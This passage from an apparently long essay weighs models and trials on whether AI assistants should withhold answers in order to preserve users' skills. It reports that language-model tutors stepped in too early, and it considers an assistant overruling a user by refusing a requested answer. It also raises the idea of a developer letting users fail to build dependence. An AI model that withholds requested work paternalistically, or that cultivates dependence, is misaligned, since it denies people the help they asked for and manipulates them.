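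Suppose she sees more than one patient and learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If she runs all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. If she runs only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns test 1's correct weight. Running all three gives a lower total error if there are at least three patients.

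The algorithm's designer sets its patience, δ, which can be read as the chance, after each patient, that there will be another. In this example, the algorithm should teach the doctor test 1 if δ is above 0.64, which means the expected number of patients is about 2.8 or more.

People who learn slowly need a longer future to make teaching worthwhile. In another of the researchers' examples, the algorithm can show a person only one of two facts each time, either an informative one that she badly misreads or a weaker one that she reads fairly well. Their formulas give these break-even points:

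| Misreading left after each use | δ above which the informative fact is better | Expected number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| Half | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 9.1 |

Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can always do as well as possible by recommending the same tests every time. Practice only makes a test more useful to the doctor, so a test worth teaching at all is worth recommending from the start. They also prove that recommendations become more informative when the algorithm is more patient or the person learns better.

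In the learner-utility and takeover models, the losses from learning fall on the learner or the helper. Here they fall on the first patients, who get worse diagnoses, while later patients benefit. Noti and colleagues suggest that in an emergency the algorithm should work with the doctor's present abilities.

An assistant may also hold back advice so that the person will listen to it later. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled a person who pays less attention to advice each time it turns out to be redundant, as drivers do with needless parking alarms. In a simulation of 100 decisions, the person decided correctly 91% of the time when the assistant saved its advice for unfamiliar situations, compared with 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. The person's chance of being right alone never changes in this model, unlike that of the trainee pilot, whose software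 holds back so that she will need it less.

### Reliance that feeds on itself

In these models the assistant decides how much to help, but in practice people often decide how much to delegate, and their choices change with their skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill and delegation change together. In their model, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate more when work done with AI seems to turn out better than their own.

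In a simplified example, an analyst gets 60% of her queries right and would reach 90% with practice. She delegates every query if the assistant is more accurate than she is, and none otherwise. If the assistant gets 50% right, she keeps practising and reaches 90%. If it gets 70% right, her results rise to 70% at once but stay there while her own skill fades, so she ends up with worse results than she would have had without it.

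Small differences in starting skill matter near the tipping point. If she had started at 72%, she would have ignored the 70% assistant and gone on to reach 90%. Huang and Vishnoi find that outcomes in their full model also depend on the starting point in this way, and that a more capable assistant can widen the range of starting points from which people lose their skill. In the simplified example, though, an assistant that gets 95% right leaves her no worse off as long as it is available.

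*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar effect at work. In its model, people choose how hard to work, and their skill grows faster with more effort but declines at a constant rate. Assistance lets them get by with less effort. More assistance would always raise productivity if skill were fixed, but because skill changes, it can lower productivity when the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain.

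*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) notes that help which actively supports learning could weaken or even reverse the link between using AI and losing skill. Its model also implies that people's skills diverge more when they stick to using AI or not using it than when they switch often. The results of all three models follow from assumptions about how skill grows and fades, so they don't show how fast a real analyst would forget how to write queries.

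### Empowerment

Another approach doesn't require predicting which skills a person will need. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) describes empowerment, a term from reinforcement learning, as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future states of the environment. Roughly, it measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. If she picks equally often among eight actions, the mutual information is 3 bits when each action leads to a different outcome and zero when they all lead to the same one.

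*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. It argues that an assistant doesn't have to guess people's goals if it helps them reach situations with many choices, because choices are useful for most goals. The researchers use a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in code that people had already written. They then train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop.

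Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and all four have 0.37, so the assistant writes the first three and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The fourth piece is probably where she has to make a decision, such as which method to use.

This protects her control over the program, but not necessarily her skill. Code that a language model can easily predict may be what a beginner needs to practise. A student who never writes a loop because the assistant always fills it in may have many choices while the assistant is running but very few without it. To account for unaided performance, a designer would have to measure her empowerment with the assistant switched off.

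### The parents' waiting rule applied to an assistant

The table sets out what each term in the takeover model might mean for an assistant.

| Term | For a parent | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | What she has seen the child do | The person's messages and attempts, where the assistant has access to them |
| Cost of waiting | Her own time and frustration | The person's time and frustration |
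| Extra value of the child's own success | His learning and pride, as the parent values them | The person's learning and pride, as she values them herself |
| Later uses | Later boxes | Later tasks that she will do without the assistant |

Parents and software assistants differ most in what they lose by waiting. A parent who is late for work has her own reasons to take over, but software loses nothing. An assistant designed to serve the analyst should count only the analyst's time, and could wait far longer than a parent would if the analyst wanted it to.

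Suppose the analyst loses 0.5 for each minute she is stuck on a query, and solving it herself adds 3 for each later query she will write unaided. If she will write one such query, the waiting rule's threshold is 0.5/3, so the assistant should wait as long as she has at least a 1 in 6 chance of solving the current one in the next minute. If she will write five, a 1 in 30 chance is enough. If she will write none and takes no pride or pleasure in solving the current one, solving it herself adds nothing, so the assistant should help at once, however capable she is.

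In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested when language models step in to help a student. A small language model played the student on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Four larger models played the teacher, reading the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and deciding after each piece whether to wait or send a message.

The teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average after 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 did so on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. On 30 brain teasers, the researchers compared the models with human volunteers:

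| On the brain teasers | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning read first | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

When the researchers showed the models the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, the models stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. They can therefore stand back when they know that the student will succeed. Without that knowledge, they act as if she were likely to fail or waiting were penalized, although the game had no such penalty. People who saw the complete reasoning still stepped in on 40% of the brain teasers the student had solved, sometimes just to praise the answer or point out a faulty step.

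The student was a language model that got only 14% of the brain teasers right, so stepping in was usually reasonable. The experiment also cannot measure what a person would have learned. It shows more about the teachers' judgement than about the harm they do, and newer models may judge differently.

### The argument for holding back

The argument that an assistant should sometimes give an analyst a hint when it could have written her query goes roughly as follows. She will later write some queries without the assistant, and she will do worse on those if it writes this one than if it gives her a hint. By her own standards, that later loss matters more than the effort she would save today. An assistant should serve her interests over time, and it can recognise such cases often enough to do more good than harm.

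The weakest assumption may be that she will work without the assistant. If the assistant is always available, k is zero and the argument fails. If she will need 50 more queries and the assistant will be unavailable for 1% of them, k is 0.5, and a hint is worth 8.5 while the finished query is worth 10. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further and concludes that if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, letting AI decide alone eventually becomes the better option.

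Srivastava and colleagues give two reasons why skill may still matter. In activities such as performance driving or rehabilitation, the skill is itself the goal. People may also have to step in when automation fails, as pilots and drivers do. In addition, the analyst may need to know something about queries to notice when the assistant has written a wrong one, so she may use her skill even on queries she delegates. These replies don't apply to many everyday requests, such as reformatting a list of addresses, where the objection is right and the assistant should do the job.

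*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) provides some direct evidence that help can lower later performance. In its randomised trials, people did worse and gave up more often once the AI help was removed. How much weight an analyst should give this loss depends on how long it lasts and whether a hint would have avoided it.

Another objection is that adults, unlike toddlers at a puzzle box, can say what they want, so the assistant could ask. This is often the best policy. Suppose the analyst has five unaided queries ahead of her with probability q, and otherwise none. Writing the query is worth 10 and a hint is worth 7 + 15q on average, so without asking, the assistant should give a hint if q is above 20%. If being asked a question lowers the value to her by 0.5 and she answers correctly, asking is worth 9.5 + 12q on average,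 which makes it the best choice when q is between about 4% and 83%. She might also have to answer only once, which would make asking even more worthwhile.

A person who says she doesn't need to practise may be sincere but mistaken. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people rely more on AI because they see how well the assisted work turns out, but they don't notice the skill they are losing until they work alone. This is a reason to tell her about the risk, and perhaps to suggest that she try a task alone now and then, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should overrule her.

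Withholding an answer the analyst has clearly asked for would be paternalistic. The three-year-olds who handed over a working phone instead of a toy one also departed from the request, but they served the adult's immediate goal. An assistant that refuses to write the query frustrates the analyst's immediate goal for the sake of something she may not want. She also knows far more about her deadlines and ambitions than the assistant does. The argument therefore supports refusing much less than it supports offering hints by default to people who have said they are studying and giving them the answer when they insist.

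An assistant may also misjudge what someone can do, as the language models did with the simulated student. If it overestimates the analyst, she wastes an afternoon on a query she could never have written. Noti and colleagues found that such errors do limited harm in their model, because the algorithm picks a much better choice despite fairly large errors about the person, and a wrong pick between nearly equal choices does little harm. But their algorithm chooses only what information a person sees. An assistant that withholds a finished answer can do more harm, so it should probably give its first hint early and make the full answer easy to get.

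Finally, the developer may gain from dependence. In the model of Noti and colleagues, whoever deploys the algorithm chooses its patience, and a company that charges for each query has little reason to help customers need fewer of them. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, people pay more attention to the assistant after they make a mistake without it, so a developer could in principle make users rely on the assistant by having it stay silent and letting them fail. Hints also make conversations longer, which may suit a company that wants more of its users' time. Outsiders can't tell which of these aims an assistant serves from its manner, so they would have to check what people can do alone after months of use.

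### Written rules for assistants

Developers can also put their intentions in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Such a document can influence how much weight an assistant gives to people's later skill in every conversation, whereas a parent decides for one child at a time. But a written description doesn't set exactly how much effort the assistant should ask of the analyst for the sake of five later queries, so one has to observe the assistant's behaviour to learn what balance training has produced.

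*HumanAgencyBench* includes a test of whether assistants encourage learning. A simulated user, usually a student working on a course, asks a question about the material and asks the assistant to guide her without stating the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives useful background and support without giving the answer away. Because the user says what she wants, the test doesn't cover the harder decision of how to respond when someone asks for an answer without mentioning learning. A test of that decision would include some users who will soon have to work alone and others who never will, with only indirect clues to tell them apart. An assistant would lose points for lecturing the second group or doing the first group's homework, and gain points for asking what the user wants.

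## Trials of AI help and unaided performance

The hint to the analyst was worth giving only because it raised her chance of writing a later query alone by an assumed 30 percentage points. Researchers measure the real effect by giving some people an AI assistant and others none, then testing everybody without it. The difference between the groups during practice shows what the assistant adds while people have it, and the difference on the test shows how it affects their unaided performance.

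### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with nearly 1,000 pupils. PsyPost reports that the trial ran over four 90-minute maths sessions at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes from grades nine to eleven.

Some pupils practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed with teachers' help but not the answer. Both ran on GPT-4. The pupils then took a test on the same material without AI.

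| Compared with pupils who never had AI | Practice grades | Test grades without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The researchers concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch and got through the problems without learning to solve them. The result for GPT Tutor supports this, but GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material to draw on, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers. GPT Tutor's hints made practice far more successful, but KQED points out that its users later did only as well without help as the pupils who had practised alone.

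GPT Base raised pupils' practice grades by 48% and lowered their test grades by 17%, so its overall effect depends on how much practice grades matter in themselves. If they mattered as much as test grades, as finished work might in a job, pupils would have come out ahead. If the test mattered three times as much, they would have come out slightly behind. At school, practice matters mainly for what it teaches, so the 17% loss is the more important result.

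The pupils may not have expected the loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, even if they were high achievers.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people extending a skill they already had. Their 52 participants had programmed in Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Half of them could use a chat assistant during the tasks. It ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and could write correct code for both tasks if asked.

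People with the assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The difference was small partly because some users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The assistant did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

On the quiz, the AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65% (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, but also describes it as 17%. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second group's average as 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to recognise errors.

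The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
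| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked alone, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed all the coding to the AI, and scored 26 points higher.

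People chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons are not experiments. Someone curious enough to ask how Trio works may well have done better on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny. The two people in the last row got the finished answer first and still learned the most. That would be interesting if they were typical, but two people are too few to tell.

### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

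Doctors who do colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use AI that flags possible growths during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how doctors who regularly use such a tool perform without it.

Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes a study, covering September 2021 to March 2022, of four Polish centres that began using an AI tool routinely in late 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without the tool after it arrived, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations before and after. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

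Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or not, and there were no centres without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, but a change in patients' age or sex doesn't explain the drop. The two detection rates imply an odds ratio of 0.73, and adjusting for age and sex gave 0.69, slightly further from 1. Busier clinics or patients with different reasons for coming could still explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) because factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

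Romańczyk suspected that overreliance was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). Even then, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to a tool that points at growths may search less carefully when it is off, and she could correct that within days if told. If she had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like, relearning it would take longer. The detection rate would drop in either case.

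The study also doesn't show whether patients were worse off overall. Suppose doctors with the tool find adenomas in 32% of examinations (an invented figure). Overall detection would then be higher than before only if they used the tool in more than about 62% of examinations, enough for the gains in those examinations to outweigh the losses in the others.

### Giving up when the help ends

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials online with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked on practice problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem with its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct answer at once. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

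| Task | Adults analysed | Solved alone after having AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions trial probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In a repeat trial, the researchers screened people with unaided questions at the start, and the gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also shrank and could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading trial found a clear difference in skipping (p = 0.008), but that trial was much smaller.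 The evidence that AI help lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up more. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slow, which in the waiting rule would make each further minute more of a burden. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do, which would leave them with a poor estimate of their chance of success. Another possibility is that people who have just lost a convenient tool are annoyed and don't feel like doing fractions, just as the children who lost the good crayons may have preferred an easy puzzle out of disappointment.

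In the repeated fractions trial, the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Both groups had practised alone, so AI help can't have caused the difference. Those who ignored the assistant were probably already better at fractions, in a way that three easy questions at the start did not pick up. Differences in earlier skill may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so that gap isn't enough to conclude that hints are harmless and answers are not.

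Another weakness of online trials is that participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on a crowdworking platform, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so even after clearer warnings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help on the last problems. If some did, the results could be biased in either direction, depending on which group cheated more.

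### Trials in which AI help improved unaided performance

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a proctored, in-person trial. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and the others could use none. Without AI, all of them took a test immediately afterwards, then returned a week later to take another test and write another essay.

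| Outcome | Gain from access to AI, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI available | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Test straight afterwards, unaided | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later, unaided | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later, unaided | 0.24 | 0.083 |

The gain on the immediate test is probably overstated, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during that test. The gain falls to 0.15 when the researchers exclude students who admitted doing so. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The gains at that point just miss the usual threshold for significance, but they appear on both the test and the essay.

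This chatbot had no special instructions to protect learning, so the kind of software can't explain why these students gained while Bastani's pupils with GPT Base lost. But the task and the rewards were different. The undergraduates knew they were there to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays. Everyone had the same 35 minutes, so a student who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. With AI, the average share of time students spent writing fell by about 5 percentage points, and the share spent reading and searching rose by about 4.

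In the chat logs, 61% of the students who used AI only worked together with it, mostly by having it explain concepts. Another 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who only had it do the work handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.14 standard deviations worse. On the later test, they scored 0.24 standard deviations below students without AI, and students who had used AI for explanations scored 0.24 above. Only about seven students can have been in the group that only had AI do the work, so the estimates for it are very rough.

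AI can also write the help in advance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people in which ChatGPT's worked solutions to maths problems raised scores by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but not reliably so. A worked solution contains the answer, so giving people an answer does not always stop them from learning. However, these learners could not ask ChatGPT to do the next problem too.

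Contractor and Reyes cite other positive results from workplaces. In a 2026 study by Autor and others, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because lawyers need to know a lot already to learn from a draft. However, Cruces and others found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI.

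### Tutoring and delegation in one model

Contractor and Reyes use a model to explain how the same chatbot can help one student and harm another. A student divides her effort between reading and writing. Both add to her knowledge, which improves her essay. If she uses AI as a tutor, each unit of reading teaches her more. If she has it write the essay, her knowledge no longer affects the result, so she has less reason to read or write.

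The table shows how much she learns when every other weight in the model is 1. Without AI she would learn 5.

| What AI adds to each unit of reading | She writes the essay herself | AI writes the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Half as much again | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| As much again | 11 | 5 |

If AI writes her essay, it has to double what reading teaches her before she learns as much as she would have without it.

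She may still prefer to delegate. In the last row, her own essay would be of quality 14, but she would rather hand in an AI essay of quality 10 because it saves her effort. If she valued knowledge twice as much, her own essay would improve to 20, and the AI essay would have to reach 16 for her to prefer it. A poor result on an unaided test therefore doesn't prove that she chose badly by her own standards. Delegating would have been a mistake only if she had misjudged what she would learn or how much she would need it later.

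### Steering people towards hints

People who choose hints differ from people who choose answers, so experiments that assign the kind of help at random are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments with a single AI tool, including the comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base.

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the chatbot to withhold answers (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 standard deviations |
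| Written guidance (Gallegos, 2026) | +0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts (Hou and others, 2026) | +0.78 |
| Required note-taking (Kreijkes and others, 2026) | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A scaffolded tutor (Bassner and others, 2026) | No clear difference |
| Written guidance (Franco and others, 2026) | No gain in exam scores |

These effects compare one way of using AI with another, so a positive effect does not mean that people learned more than they would have without AI. Students who used GPT Tutor did better than those who used GPT Base, but only as well as those who worked alone. In the trial by Franco and others, the guidance got students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. Copying less is apparently not enough to raise scores if students don't use the time to think about the problem.

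OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all added study or learning modes to their chatbots in 2025. These modes ask questions and give hints, much as GPT Tutor did, but none of the six experiments tested one. Pupils using GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial could not switch to the version that gave answers, whereas users can usually leave a study mode, for example when they have a deadline. If only people who would have asked for hints anyway turn the mode on, it will look effective in usage data but change very little.

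Few trials have involved younger children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* mentions one study in which primary pupils improved at word problems using a ChatGPT-based system that adapted its support to them, and calls the result promising but not generalisable. It also warns that young children may be especially likely to accept what a chatbot tells them. Experiments on how children respond to human help are therefore still better evidence of how a six-year-old would respond to a hint from a machine.

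### Pooled results

Contractor and Reyes average the results of 14 other studies and estimate that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). They warn that many of the studies tested specially adapted systems, that some compared AI with another kind of teaching instead of ordinary study, and that others let students with AI spend more or less time than the other students. The average is therefore weak evidence of the effect of any one chatbot.

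Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity*, pooled ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 students, and found that results depended on whether students could use AI in the exam. In the seven studies that barred it, students who had learned with AI did about as well as the others (−0.06, interval −0.36 to 0.24). In the three that allowed it, they did much better (0.76, interval 0.24 to 1.28). The average over all ten studies is 0.14, which describes neither situation, so a report that AI raises exam scores is hard to interpret without knowing whether students could use it in the exam.

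The two meta-analyses don't contradict each other, since 0.19 lies inside the interval for programming exams without AI. But AI may help learning less in programming than in other subjects, because a chatbot can do the whole exercise for the student.

Individual differences can be large even when the average effect is near zero. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did much better on a task with a standard assistant, but not reliably better than others once it was removed. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). They may have learned less because they relied on it more, or people who were worse at the task may have relied on it more from the start.

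### How long the loss lasts and whether it matters

Most of these trials can show only short-term losses. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz in the same session. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the gain on their test shrank from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points, though the change could be due to chance. A loss may also fade, or it may grow if people keep using AI every day and miss the practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework retained less, but a lasting gap after one course isn't evidence that the gap widens.

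Field data cover longer periods than trials but offer less control. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out. The researchers compared problems that were easier and harder to hand to a chatbot, in supervised and unsupervised settings, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge it builds. The students were not assigned to use AI, so the conclusion depends on whether anything else changed for the same problems over the same period. However, the data come from ordinary homework rather than 15-minute sessions with paid participants.

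Data from AI companies can't settle the matter either. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage records show what people ask for and get, but not whether they become better at doing the task alone. An employee who stops asking about spreadsheets may have learned to use them, or may have changed jobs.

A loss of skill matters only if the person will need the skill. The endoscopists clearly did, because they still did examinations without AI. Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers need to find errors in order to check code that AI has written, and their participants lost most in that skill. The need for fractions is less obvious, since adults have calculators. Liu and colleagues argue that people who can't do fractions can't go on to algebra, which is a good reason to worry about schoolchildren but a weaker one to worry about the adults they tested.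 None of the trials followed people for long enough to see whether they were later held back by what they had failed to learn.

### Stronger models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, so every result with a named chatbot comes from an outdated model. This matters less for the harm from getting answers. The assistant for the fractions already had the right solutions, and the one for the programming tasks could already write correct code, so a stronger model could hardly have made it easier to skip the work.

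*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4. The paper's explanation is that teaching tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do.

The strength of the AI model matters more for tasks that older models did badly. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students have more reason to delegate when a chatbot writes better essays, and less when it explains better, because reading becomes more valuable. New chatbots usually do both better, and we can't tell from the trials which effect will be larger. How people use the software may also matter. Shen and Tamkin saw participants reread the instructions and rewrite their questions before sending them, which probably taught them something. The researchers expect people to learn even less with coding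 agents, which need fewer questions from the user.

### What the trials estimate

In the analyst example, a finished query was worth 10 and a hint 7, and the hint made each later unaided query worth 3 more. The trials allow a rough estimate of that gain. In the fractions trial with a pretest, people who had asked for hints later solved 11 percentage points more of the problems than people who had asked for answers. If the analyst gained as much, each later query would be worth 1.1 more, and the hint would be the better choice only if she had at least three queries, rather than two, to write alone. The real effect is probably smaller, since people who ask for hints seem to differ from people who ask for answers.

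As with the effects of taking over, much depends on how fast the benefit of the hint fades. Suppose she writes one query alone each week, starting at once, and the benefit halves every week, roughly as the gain on the undergraduates' test did. However many queries she writes, the total benefit never exceeds 2.2, which is less than the 3 she loses by getting the hint, so a single hint would not be worth it. Regular practice with hints might be worth it if it slows the fading, but no trial here gave people hints for months and then tested them.

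Hardly any of the trials measured what people gain from getting the answer. Shen and Tamkin found that the assistant reduced participants' learning and saved them little time on average. Contractor and Reyes found that students enjoyed the task more with AI, by 0.58 on a ten-point scale (p = 0.063).

The trials also differ in whether people chose the kind of help that served them later. Most people doing fractions asked mainly for answers, and half of the programmers whose sessions the researchers sorted used the assistant in ways associated with low quiz scores. Only 9% of the undergraduates who used AI left the work entirely to it. The models imply roughly this pattern, given how each group was rewarded. The fractions participants got the same pay whether they learned or not, and the programmers got a flat $150 and instructions to work fast, while the undergraduates earned prizes for knowing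 the material. But the undergraduates also attended a selective college, so the rewards may not fully explain the difference.

People can also choose badly because they misjudge how help affects them, and experience seems to correct only some people's expectations. The Turkish pupils overestimated what they had learned. In the experiment with 97 participants, people who had used the assistant rated their success on the unaided task higher than others did, although they had not reliably done better. But the undergraduates who had been allowed AI estimated its effect on their later test scores at 3 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9, whereas those without it guessed 25.5.

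Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning in the fractions trial, so nobody had a reason to prepare. They could tell half of the participants at the start that they will have to solve the last problems alone, and pay them for each one they get right. This would help to separate poor judgement from a sensible lack of interest. If the forewarned participants asked for hints, the others had probably just seen no use for the skill, and an assistant could do most of its job by asking users what they will have to do later. If the forewarned participants still asked for answers and then failed, an assistant would have better grounds for suggesting hints before users request them.
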